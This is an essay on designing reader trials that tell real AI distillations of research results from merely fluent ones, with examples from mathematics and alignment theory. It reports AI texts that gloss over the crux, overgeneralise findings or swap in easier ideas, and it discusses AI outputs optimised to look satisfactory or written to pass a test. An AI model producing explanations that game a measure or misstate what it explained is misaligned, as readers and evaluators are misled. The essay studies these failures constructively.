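No published experiment seems to have tested researchers on AI explanations of results at the frontier of their field. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) comes closest. It describes software that uses AI to link related parts of a research paper, and a study in which University of Pennsylvania students, with about a year of research experience on average, read a paper and took a quiz on it. Of the 56 students, 38 took part in pilots, leaving 18 for the comparison. If nine read each version, the difference would have to be around 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which is far larger than most explanations could be expected to produce. The software also helps readers navigate a paper rather than reworking its ideas, as a distillation would.

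Researchers are absent partly because some of these studies excluded anyone with training in the subject. This is sensible in a study of public understanding, since readers who already know the answers reveal little about the text. But specialists need prior knowledge to read a frontier result at all, so a study of research debt has to include readers with training and measure what they already know.

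The explanations in these studies were also much shorter than a distillation of a research paper would be. Most were a few hundred words long, and even the proofs took students only minutes to read. A text that helps someone through five minutes of reading may not help her through 40 hours, when she has to remember for days why a definition matters. Most of the models are also old: GPT-4 wrote all the discharge letters, and even GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models probably make fewer omissions and factual errors, but that wouldn't show that specialists learn more from their explanations.

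The best available evidence about specialists comes from accounts such as Yuen's. After a proof answered his own question, he spent about an hour asking ChatGPT why it worked and came away frustrated. Nobody tested him afterwards, but a reader's report of confusion is fairly good evidence. A specialist's report of satisfaction would be harder to interpret without a test.

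## What trial would tell a real AI distillation from an apparent one?

To find out whether specialists learn from AI explanations, researchers need a trial that an explanation can't pass just by being well written. An AI can write a clear and almost entirely accurate explanation of a research result that still leaves readers unable to use the idea. The design of the trial depends on how this failure happens.

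### How a clear text can miss the idea

The AI may bury the crux or leave it out. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which experts refereed 39 AI solutions. The referees often found that a solution handled routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. In some solutions, the only support for a key claim was a mention of "standard arguments" or a citation to papers that didn't contain it. Since then, AI systems have not improved at proving and explaining at the same rate. In October's third round, the best system solved nine of ten problems, but a third of its responses got negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026).

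These solutions were written for referees, so an AI trying to teach newcomers might do better. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) also reports that newer models write clearer and better organised mathematics. Human authors have the same fault. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, the mathematician Timothy Gowers has stressed that finished proofs commonly omit the moves that led to their discovery.

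An AI can also broaden a claim beyond its evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in summaries by experts.

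Changing the tense is a minor error, and some of the broader conclusions may have been true. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's Claude models overgeneralised little or not at all. But the problem may begin with what the AI reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that the one model it tested judged the main result of some papers to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The equivalent in mathematics would be calling the Jacobian conjecture false without adding that it is still open in two dimensions.

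Sometimes an easier or more familiar idea takes the place of the new one. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked AI models whether anyone had studied each of 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers that the models couldn't have seen. The models often cited an earlier paper as nearly answering the question. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong because the earlier paper differed in several important ways. The models rejected 31 of those 34 when Zyskind had them check the papers separately. So they could usually tell the ideas apart, but treated them as nearly the same when writing an ordinary answer.

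Even light editing by an LLM can change a writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

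A substituted idea is hard to spot when it is true. Someone could explain the Jacobian counterexample using only the fact that a cubic has three factors, without mentioning the resultant. The explanation would be correct and short, but its readers would probably answer 4 instead of 8 when asked how many pairs give a typical quartic.

### Friction, and how AI builds a proof

Tao worries that an explanation can also be too smooth. He writes that the difficult parts of a human-written proof usually keep some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. These show readers where to slow down. Typos and disorganisation are "artificial" friction, which does little to help readers. Tao argues that heavy polishing by AI may remove both kinds, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".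 He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in his frustrated notes, as an example of useful friction. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

Tao is not a typical reader, and we don't hear from the students who gave up on Bourgain. A writer could also mark the hard step by saying that it is hard. To test whether readers learn less from a polished proof, a trial could give some readers the proof as written and others the same text with the difficult steps pointed out.

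Better evidence exists on how AI proofs differ from human ones. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. The researchers then compared the citations in the AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid. They measured overlap by dividing the number of items cited in both proofs by the number cited in either. Repeated runs of one model had an average overlap of about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Heath.

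The AI proofs tended to start again from the foundations. About 40 per cent of their citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent in Heath. For example, to prove Proposition 5.18 (if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d), Euclid derives a contradiction using three earlier theorems, while the AI checked the definition of proportion directly. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

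Convention explains part of the gap, since Heath often leaves a definition uncited when its use is obvious. But the AI proofs also cited theorems from further back. Li and colleagues suggest this could make the proofs harder to read, because a reader has to keep returning to distant material. They didn't test any readers, however, and a newcomer who doesn't know the established theorems might even prefer a proof that avoids them.

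### Four texts about one result

The trial should randomly assign each reader to one of four texts: the source paper, an expert's distillation, the AI's text, or the AI's text with its crux removed. The source shows how much work readers face without any distillation. The expert's version shows how much a good explanation can help, and so whether the test can detect one. The version without the crux shows how much of the AI text's effect comes from the crux rather than from the rest of the text.

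The Komlós conjecture would make good material for a trial. It says that for any list of vectors of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of the sum stays below a fixed constant. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how Guo, Fang and Lu released a technical proof that used heavy machinery, and how Afonso Bandeira then wrote a simplified version on a blog. Much of the machinery was unnecessary for anyone who didn't want the best possible constant. The trial could use Guo, Fang and Lu's paper as the source and Bandeira's post as the expert's distillation. Other mathematicians have since found quite different proofs, but a trial should avoid mixing them, because readers of different proofs have different key ideas to learn.

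Bandeira's post is online, so an AI with web access could rework its exposition, and the trial would then compare the post with a paraphrase of it. In First Proof's second round, several AI solutions borrowed phrases and even labels from an earlier paper by the person who had set the problem, without citing it. The AI should therefore work from the source alone, without a search tool, and its training should have ended before anyone posted a good explanation. It would be safer still to use a newly proved result that nobody has yet explained.

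The expert should also work without AI. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that Tao disclosed that his "digestion" reported AI-generated thoughts he had obtained while writing the post. That doesn't make it a worse explanation, but it would be a poor benchmark for what people can do unaided. Researchers should also use the first text the AI produces, or one picked at random, because choosing the best of twenty would test the AI together with a human editor.

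### Removing the crux

Someone has to state the crux before anyone can remove it. First Proof asks each mathematician who contributes a problem to register in advance a short statement of what is new in the argument and how the proof works. The trial could require the same kind of statement before anyone sees the texts.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint from which experts could reconstruct it, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". To help check the choice, the researchers could give candidate hints to a few experts who don't know the proof. If "count the ways to pick one factor of a cubic" is enough for them to rebuild most of the Jacobian argument, it is probably close to the crux. Newcomers would need a longer hint, since they lack the routine knowledge that experts use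 to fill in the rest.

An editor then replaces the crux of the AI's text with something true, relevant and about equally long. In a text about the Jacobian counterexample, the editor would keep the history, the three formulas and the check that three points share an image, but replace the passage on factors and the resultant, perhaps with an account of how software expands the determinant. The edited version should still read well. A small pilot can confirm that readers rate the two versions about the same, and that experts can't easily rebuild the argument from the edited one.

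If the editor can't find the crux in the AI's text, that is already a result. An expert can then reverse the comparison by adding the missing idea. If scores rise, the omission was holding readers back.

The closest precedent is the pension experiment's use of empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues had earlier tested such explanations with chess puzzles, where people also did worse with them than with informative ones. A text without its crux still contains plenty of facts, so it is harder to outperform than an empty explanation and more like an apparent distillation.

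### From the pretest to the delayed test

Readers first take a pretest of the skills the topic requires. They then study their text for as long as they like, up to a generous limit, while software records their active reading time. They rate the text before the test, so that their scores can't influence their ratings.

The trial should hide who wrote each text from everyone who doesn't need to know. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers often guessed wrongly whether authors had used AI, and found work less credible when they suspected AI use. All four texts should therefore have the same layout and no author's name. Asking readers at the end to guess who wrote their text would show whether the authorship stayed hidden.

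In practice, a reader stuck on a source paper would ask a chatbot for help, so forbidding chatbots makes the source look harder than it is. But if chatbots are allowed, a reader given the text without the crux can ask one for it. It seems best to keep chatbots out of the main trial and, if there are enough readers, add a fifth group who read the source with a chatbot. Everyone takes the tests unaided.

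The test should include a reconstruction, some transfer problems and at least one boundary case. Someone who isn't writing the texts should set the problems, and neither the expert nor the AI should see them. The delayed test, two weeks later, should use a second set of problems of similar difficulty. Half of each group should get the two sets in reverse order, because otherwise a harder second set would look like forgetting.

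First Proof's second round is a good model for marking readers' answers. The organisers gave each AI system a random animal name and assigned two or three referees to each solution. In the third round, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The trial's markers should likewise score correctness separately from style.

### What each result would mean

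The researchers should decide how to interpret the results before collecting them. "Score" here means a score on the hidden problems, achieved without help.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The AI text's readers score higher than readers of the source and of the version without the crux, and still do two weeks later | A real distillation |
| They score about the same as the source's readers after much less reading, and higher than readers without the crux | A real distillation, which saves time instead of raising scores |
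| They rate the text well above the source, but score no higher and save no time | An apparent distillation |
| They score the same with and without the crux, while the expert's readers score higher | An apparent distillation: the AI text contains the crux but doesn't get it across |
| Readers of all four texts score the same | A poor test, or readers who already knew the idea |
| The AI text's readers lead on the day but not two weeks later | An explanation that readers can follow but don't retain |
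| They solve the transfer problems but also apply the idea where it fails | A broadened claim, or an easier idea in place of the real one |

High ratings don't count against a text. They become a warning sign when transfer stays flat.

Readers of the two AI versions might score the same because the AI described the crux badly, or because the problems didn't require it. If the expert's readers do better, the problems test something that a text can teach and the AI text didn't.

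Both AI versions might also beat the source by the same amount. Plainer prose and a few definitions would then account for the whole gain. These changes could still help readers, but it would be wrong to say the AI had explained the idea.

### How many readers?

The number of readers depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. Let d be the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

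**15.7 / d²**

readers. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, and the 2 from having two groups whose averages are both uncertain. A difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 readers per group, which happens to be the number Shymanski and colleagues had. A difference of 0.2 takes about 392.

Four groups of 63 make 252 readers. If the researchers compare the AI text with each of the other three, they have three chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number to 84 per group, or 336 in total. A pretest lowers the total to about 215 if its scores correlate with test scores at 0.6.

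Testing each reader on both kinds of text reduces the number of readers needed far more. One reader can study one result from the source and a second result from the AI's text, while another reader does the reverse. If readers' two scores correlate at 0.6, the trial needs about 15.7 × (1 − 0.6)/d² readers. At d = 0.5, that is about 26 people in total, compared with 126 in two separate groups. However, each person has to read twice as much and may approach the second text differently after seeing the first test.

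Showing that two texts are equally good takes more readers than people usually expect. With 63 readers per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.35 standard deviations either side of the measured difference. So even if average scores with and without the crux were identical, including the crux could still raise scores by about a third of a standard deviation. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 standard deviations either side takes about 192 readers per group. Researchers who call a text an apparent distillation should report this interval, not just the lack of a significant difference.

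At 25 hours per reader, 252 readers would spend 6,300 hours on the trial, while the invented distillation at the start saved its field 2,700. It would therefore make no sense to run a trial like this for every explanation, but it would for a method, such as a particular model with a particular prompt, that might produce thousands of them. The trial would then have to cover many results, because a model that explains one combinatorial proof well could explain geometry badly. With a fixed number of readers, we would learn more about the model from ten topics with 25 readers each than from one topic with 250.

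### Hours per passing reader

An AI text may take a quarter of the time to read but leave most readers unable to pass the test. One way to combine reading time and scores is to divide the average hours per reader by the share of readers who pass, which gives the hours a field spends for each person who understands the result.

| Text | Hours per reader | Share who pass | Hours per passing reader |
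|---|---|---|---|
| Source paper | 40 | 60% | 67 |
| Slick AI text | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Real distillation | 25 | 60% | 42 |

Suppose, with invented figures but a plausible pattern, that a hundred readers of the slick text spend 1,000 hours in total and ten of them come to understand the result, while a hundred readers of the source spend 4,000 hours and sixty understand it. The slick text then takes 50% more reading time for each reader who understands (100 hours, compared with about 67), even though it looks four times as efficient when only total reading time is measured.

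Readers who fail with the slick text could go on to the source. If reading the slick text first neither helped nor hindered them, the average reader would spend 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 hours and 64 per cent would eventually pass, which is 72 hours per passing reader, only slightly worse than starting with the source. But this assumes that everyone who failed knows they failed, and outside a trial nobody tests them.

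Hours per passing reader can hide a low pass rate. If 24 per cent of the slick text's readers passed, it would take 42 hours per passing reader, as good as the real distillation, even though about three quarters of its readers would not have understood the idea. A field that needs only a few people to understand a result might accept that, but a doctoral student who needs to understand it herself would not, so researchers should report the pass rate as well.

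### Can a weaker AI model stand in for the readers?

Recruiting 252 people with the right background is slow and expensive, while AI models can process any text immediately. One method is to score a text by how much it improves a weaker model's performance. The researchers choose a model that usually fails the test problems. They test it many times, both without any text and with the explanation in its prompt. The text's score is the rise in the share of problems the model solves.

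Suppose the weaker model solves 20 per cent of the problems alone, 50 per cent with the AI's text and 60 per cent with the expert's. The AI's text adds 30 points and the expert's adds 40. If the model solves 48 per cent with the version of the AI's text that lacks the crux, then only 2 of the 30 points come from the crux, and the rest come from definitions and background.

The evidence that such scores predict what people learn is thin. QAEval, which has a model answer questions from a text, was the best of the automatic measures that Guo and colleagues tried. That is encouraging, but finding answers in a short summary is much easier than using an idea from a proof. Zyskind also had AI models read an AI's advice and decide whether a researcher should pursue a project. The models advised explaining what was new in 84 per cent of cases when the advice was unclear about whether the question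 was open, and in 23 per cent when it was clear. This shows that wording affects AI readers, but not that it would affect people in the same way.

A model's prior knowledge is a serious problem because researchers can't remove it the way they can remove a paper from the prompt. Zyskind replaced the most closely related paper in the models' reading list with a less relevant one, to see whether they would describe an open question more clearly as open. The share of vague answers fell by 47 percentage points when the model didn't recall the missing paper, but by only 14 when it did. In a test of explanations, a model that partly recalls a proof could supply a missing crux itself, and the text without the crux would score as well as the full one. Using results from after the model's training avoids this, but only until a newer model has been trained on them.

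Models also find different things difficult than people do. A person may lose track of the argument on page 30 of a 62-page proof, or forget on Thursday a definition she learned on Monday. A model has all 62 pages in its prompt and doesn't have to remember them, so it probably has little trouble with the distant references that Li and colleagues think make AI proofs hard to follow. But it may fail to understand a rough diagram that would help a person immediately. A text that suits a weaker model may therefore be a poor one for a doctoral student.

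Researchers could check how closely models' scores match people's by testing both on the same explanations, but they would need many explanations. If the scores for 20 explanations correlated at 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the models might be a good substitute for people or nearly useless. Until somebody has run a larger test, AI readers are best for screening drafts. If a weaker model gains nothing from a text, or gains just as much when the crux is removed, the writer should look at the text again before asking 252 people to read it.

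### Can an AI mark the answers?

Marking is a more promising job for AI, since the human readers still do the learning. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) shows a typical setup. The AI receives the problem, a correct solution, a marking scheme and the proof to mark, then returns a score from 0 to 7 and a list of specific errors. *QEDBench* (2026) compares AI judges with human ones on university-level proofs.

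Research proofs are harder to grade. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI graders against the referees' reports from First Proof's second round. It blocked the graders from First Proof's website, where they could have found the reports, and had them first check whether each proof addressed the assigned problem. A trial should include the same check, because a reader who has mistaken the idea for an easier one may give an excellent answer to an easier question.

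All three works concern proofs that AI systems wrote. But answers from people who have just met an idea are full of half-right steps and private notation, so an AI marker needs testing on those answers. Li and colleagues show one way to audit a marker. Their AI judge found 29 errors in three runs of Euclid proofs, and 26 remained after two human experts reviewed them all. The experts checked only a sample of the proofs that the judge had passed, so they could have overlooked errors that it missed.

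An AI marker might also mark readers of AI text more leniently, because their answers may echo phrases it would have used itself. Suppose 20 per cent of readers in each group deserve to pass, but the marker wrongly passes one in ten of those who should fail in the AI text's group. That group's pass rate would appear to be 28 per cent, and the AI text would seem better than it is. Abdulhai and colleagues report that AI-written peer reviews at a leading machine-learning conference gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews, and put less weight on clarity. This gives some reason to worry about leniency, though reviewers chose whether to use AI, so other factors may explain part of the difference. In a trial, human markers should re-mark a random sample from every group, without seeing the AI's marks, and compare how often it erred in each.

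### Writing to the test

Once people use a test to decide which explanations to publish or which model to buy, writers will start trying to pass it. Tao quotes Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and thinks AI is especially prone to this problem. He argues that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output, so it is unusually good at doing well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track.

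Writing to the test is harmless if the test is exactly what readers need to do. If the criterion is to prove the central lemma on a blank page, an author who drills readers in that lemma is teaching them what they need. Transfer problems are different because they only sample the uses an idea might have. An author who knew that the test would ask about quartics could add a paragraph on quartics. Her readers would then answer 8 without understanding the resultant, and would fail a question about quintics.

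A developer who trains a model to write explanations that raise a weaker model's score may unintentionally teach it to fill them with hints that help with the kinds of problem in the training set. The explanations might even come to rely on phrasing that raises the weaker model's score but means little to people.

A measure can improve without a clear benefit to readers. Before Zyskind's correction for vague answers, 8 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's answers plainly described an open question as open. The correction, a fixed template that begins with the model's own judgement, raised that share to 95 per cent. But the results were mixed when AI readers used the corrected answers to advise on projects.

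The version without the crux helps identify a text that earns its score from hints about particular problems, because removing the crux will hardly lower that score. Researchers can also compare scores on published problems with scores on hidden ones. If the problems are equally hard, readers of a text that explains the idea should do about equally well on both, while readers of a text written to the test should do worse on the hidden ones. But hidden problems stay hidden for only one trial, so experts would have to write fresh ones for every new trial of AI explanations, just as First Proof has needed ten new problems for each round.

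## Do the tests work for conceptual research with no agreed answers?

A marker can check that the answer to the quartic question is 8. But much AI alignment research consists of arguments about what words such as "agent" or "goal" should mean, and experts may disagree about the answer to almost any question an examiner would want to ask. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically look up the answer and there is no accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments.

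In conceptual work, it is harder to notice when an explanation has replaced the original idea with a simpler one. Readers may never come across a calculation that reveals the difference, like the quartic for Tao's argument, and the simpler idea may sound more sensible than the original.

### Distillation in AI alignment

In April 2022 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, published *Call For Distillers* on LessWrong. He thought many technical alignment researchers were poor at writing up their results. He had published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because it took so long to explain, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He wanted some people to specialise in explaining published work and others to join a researcher or small team and write up its thinking regularly. He expected the scarcest skills to be inventing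 new examples and finding the intuitive story behind the mathematics.

Later that month, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a distillation contest to students everywhere, with a first prize of $2,500. It received 48 entries. Two judges from a panel of five people working in alignment scored each entry. They marked depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, gave an overall rating out of ten, and could add as many points as they liked for merits that the other categories missed. The organiser divided each score by that judge's average so that entries with strict judges wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

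The judges assessed the texts, but nobody tested any readers. People who already work in alignment are badly placed to notice what a newcomer would miss. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful but wasn't tested on them. The contest was partly meant to find students who might go into AI safety, and it may have done that well. The winning entry explained some of Wentworth's own work, and the organiser, after consulting him, reported that its writer was about ready for a research training programme.

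A later comment on *Call For Distillers* describes a wave of distillation projects. Some were great, but many seemed "kinda meh", and the commenter had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so beginners wrote many of them, which lowered the average quality. This is one reader's impression, but we would expect it if nobody checked whether the texts worked.

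As an easy check, another commenter suggested sitting beside someone from the intended audience and asking her to think aloud as she reads. This can show when a reader swaps the idea for a more familiar one. If she says "so this just means that everyone uses the same categories", the writer can see which sentence misled her. Her test scores shouldn't count in a trial, though, because thinking aloud may itself improve her understanding. Hodds and colleagues' students understood more when they explained each line to themselves.

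### A concept with a formal core

Some alignment concepts have a mathematical statement, which an examiner can test like any other mathematics. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Alice and Bob each model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and their models give the same probabilities. Each model explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, called a latent. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever latent Bob uses, hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

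Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent meets both. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two cards are both red or both blue, and each card also carries its own random number. The colour is a natural latent because you can learn it from either card, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one card from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which you can measure from any reasonably large chunk of the gas.

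The proof assumes that both latents mediate and shows that Alice can have her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. In a reconstruction test, a reader would have to prove both directions.

First, suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so Alice's latent as worked out from X₁ is independent of Alice's latent as worked out from X₂. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So fixing Bob's latent fixes Alice's too.

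The other direction starts from the fact that X₁ itself mediates, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from it. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. Seeing that an observation can serve as a latent is the key step and deserves most of the marks for this half.

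Wentworth and Lorell prove the first half with diagrams that also cover cases where the conditions hold only approximately. A reader who gives the shorter argument above should get full marks for the exact case. She might still not know what the theorem has to do with people and AI systems, so an examiner needs other tests too.

### Sorting cases under a definition

An examiner can give readers new cases and ask which ones fit the definition, and why. These would suit natural latents:

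| Proposed latent | Natural? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cards' colour, written as 0 or 1 | Yes | Renaming the colours loses nothing. |
| The colour and the first card's number | No | It mediates, but the second card doesn't reveal the first card's number. |
| A constant | No | Either card "reveals" it, but the cards still share a colour that it doesn't explain. |
| A die's unknown bias, from two single rolls | No | It mediates, but one roll doesn't reveal the bias. |
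| A die's unknown bias, from two sets of 500 rolls | Approximately | Both sets give about the same estimate. |
| Whether most flips of a coin of unknown bias are heads, from two batches of 1,000 | No | Either batch usually reveals it, but 900 heads in one batch predicts more heads in the other than 510 would. |

The last case comes from Wentworth and Lorell, who use it to illustrate a step in their proof. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.)

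Wrong answers can show which simpler idea a reader has learned. If she thinks a natural latent is just a hidden cause, she will accept the bias of the die after single rolls. If she thinks it is whatever two things have in common, she will accept the majority of the coin flips. A good set of cases includes, for each simpler idea a reader is likely to learn, at least one case where that idea leads to a wrong answer.

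If a concept has no formal definition, several experts should sort the cases independently before any reader sees them. The cases they agree on can go into the test. For the rest, readers can instead explain why someone might classify each case either way.

### Objections and planted errors

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the view that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion, especially when they know what the argument responds to. Philosophers may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can often agree on whether an objection to it is relevant.

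One example in the dataset is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Another objection is that the second premise is the moral one, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. This objection got 0.95, 1 and 1. The two objections sound alike, and Claude Opus 4 gave the first one 0.9. Asking readers to state the strongest objection and name the premise it attacks can show who has followed the argument.

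A strong objection to the work on natural latents is that it assumes Alice and Bob agree about the observations, but no two minds make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* raises this objection to its authors' own work. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 10,000 random bits. Bob thinks they are independent. Alice agrees, except that she gives a 1 per cent chance to the second being a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point.

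Alice's latent is the copied string if there was a copy, and blank otherwise. It mediates exactly, and either string alone leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is very nearly natural. Bob thinks there is nothing to explain and uses a constant. Someone who knows only Bob's constant is on average about 100 bits short of knowing Alice's latent, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing 10,000 bits. The theorem tolerates approximate mediation and redundancy, but here the agreement between the two models is approximate.

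Examiners can also plant an error in a variant of the argument and ask readers to find it. For example, a variant could say, "Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, so Bob's latent is a function of Alice's." This reverses the conclusion. Bob's latent could be the colour together with the first card's number, which nobody can work out from the colour. A subtler variant requires Bob to make the same predictions as Alice but drops the requirement that his latent mediate. Bob could then record that the colours always match and use a constant as his latent. Some variants should contain no error.

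### Predicting the author's answer

If a concept exists only in prose, its author may be the only person who can say what it was meant to cover. The examiner asks the author new questions and seals the answers. Readers then predict what the author said, and the author marks their predictions without knowing which text each reader studied.

Two questions about natural latents are examples of what to ask, although a real test would need questions that Wentworth and Lorell haven't answered in print. Does every pair of observations have a natural latent? If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same parts of the world, can they start talking immediately? Wentworth and Lorell answer no to both. Natural latents don't always exist, and even when they do, Alice and Bob still have to work out which words refer to which latents. A reader who thinks the explanation showed that all minds share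 the same concepts would probably get both wrong.

Readers may be able to guess some answers from the author's general opinions. A comparison group who have read the author's other work, but neither the source nor the explanation, would show how often they could do this. The examiner should also ask the author the same questions again a month later. If he gives the same answer to only eight out of ten, it isn't reasonable to expect readers to predict all ten. He may have changed his mind since publication, so the questions should ask what he meant at the time.

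Authors don't always have time for this. The questions and answers could instead come from their replies in comment threads and recorded talks, as long as neither the readers nor the writer of the explanation has seen them.

### When the scorers disagree

Readers' scores can't be more reliable than the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) aimed to find out whether AI models could judge which research proposals are better, and reported how often alignment researchers agree with one another on such judgements.

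Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The four first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair she hadn't talked to. Before discussion, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, and chance would give 50. Discussion didn't help by itself, since overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent, but agreement was 68 per cent on judgements in which the researcher had strong confidence.

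The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's choice 77 per cent of the time. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance, so none of them could have replaced the human scorers.

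Some of the disagreement came from haste. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. In 17 per cent of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6 per cent both found the text confusing. More time and clearer writing might prevent those. But more careful reading wouldn't settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

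The effect on a reader test is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions. Suppose each question has a right answer, and two equally good experts each get it right with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

**A = p² + (1 − p)²**

If A is 68 per cent, p is 80 per cent. A reader who answered every question correctly would therefore score only 80 per cent against one expert's key. Differences between texts shrink as well:

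| Experts agree | A perfect reader scores | A true 20-point difference appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 5 points |
| 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| 77% | 87% | 15 points |
| 90% | 95% | 18 points |

Testing more readers doesn't correct errors in the answer key, because everyone's answers are marked against the same mistakes. Adding experts to the panel that writes the key can help. If each expert is independently right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90 per cent of the time. This works only for questions that have a right answer. When experts disagree because they value different things, a majority vote only shows which values are more common on the panel.

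*TASTE* asked for opinions about which research was worth doing, and experts may well agree more about what a particular argument says. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the best possible judge would score about 85 out of 100 on their expanded set of rated arguments, because the human ratings are noisy. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that this score is based on a correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with the 77 per cent in *TASTE*.

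Coarse marks also reduce disagreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* reports that experts disagreed substantially about detailed scores for product ideas but agreed more when they only had to pick out the good ones. Similarly, four raters in Cooper and colleagues' dataset gave one objection to approval voting strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but overall scores from 0.27 to 0.35. A trial of conceptual explanations should probably mark each answer as right, partly right or wrong, and report how often the markers agreed.

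### Understanding an idea and then rejecting it

Readers can pass every one of these tests on an idea that is wrong. A clear astrology textbook could teach people to sort cases, spot planted errors and predict what an astrologer would say. The tests measure whether readers have learned an idea, so a high score shouldn't count as evidence that the idea is true or useful. Somebody still has to check that by other means.

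Readers also shouldn't lose marks for rejecting the idea. One reviewer who had studied Wentworth's work thought his technical ideas in this area were oversold. A reader who comes up with the example of the copied strings has understood natural latents better than one who simply accepts the theorem. Researchers can ask readers whether they believe the idea, but they should ask after the test and not score the answers.

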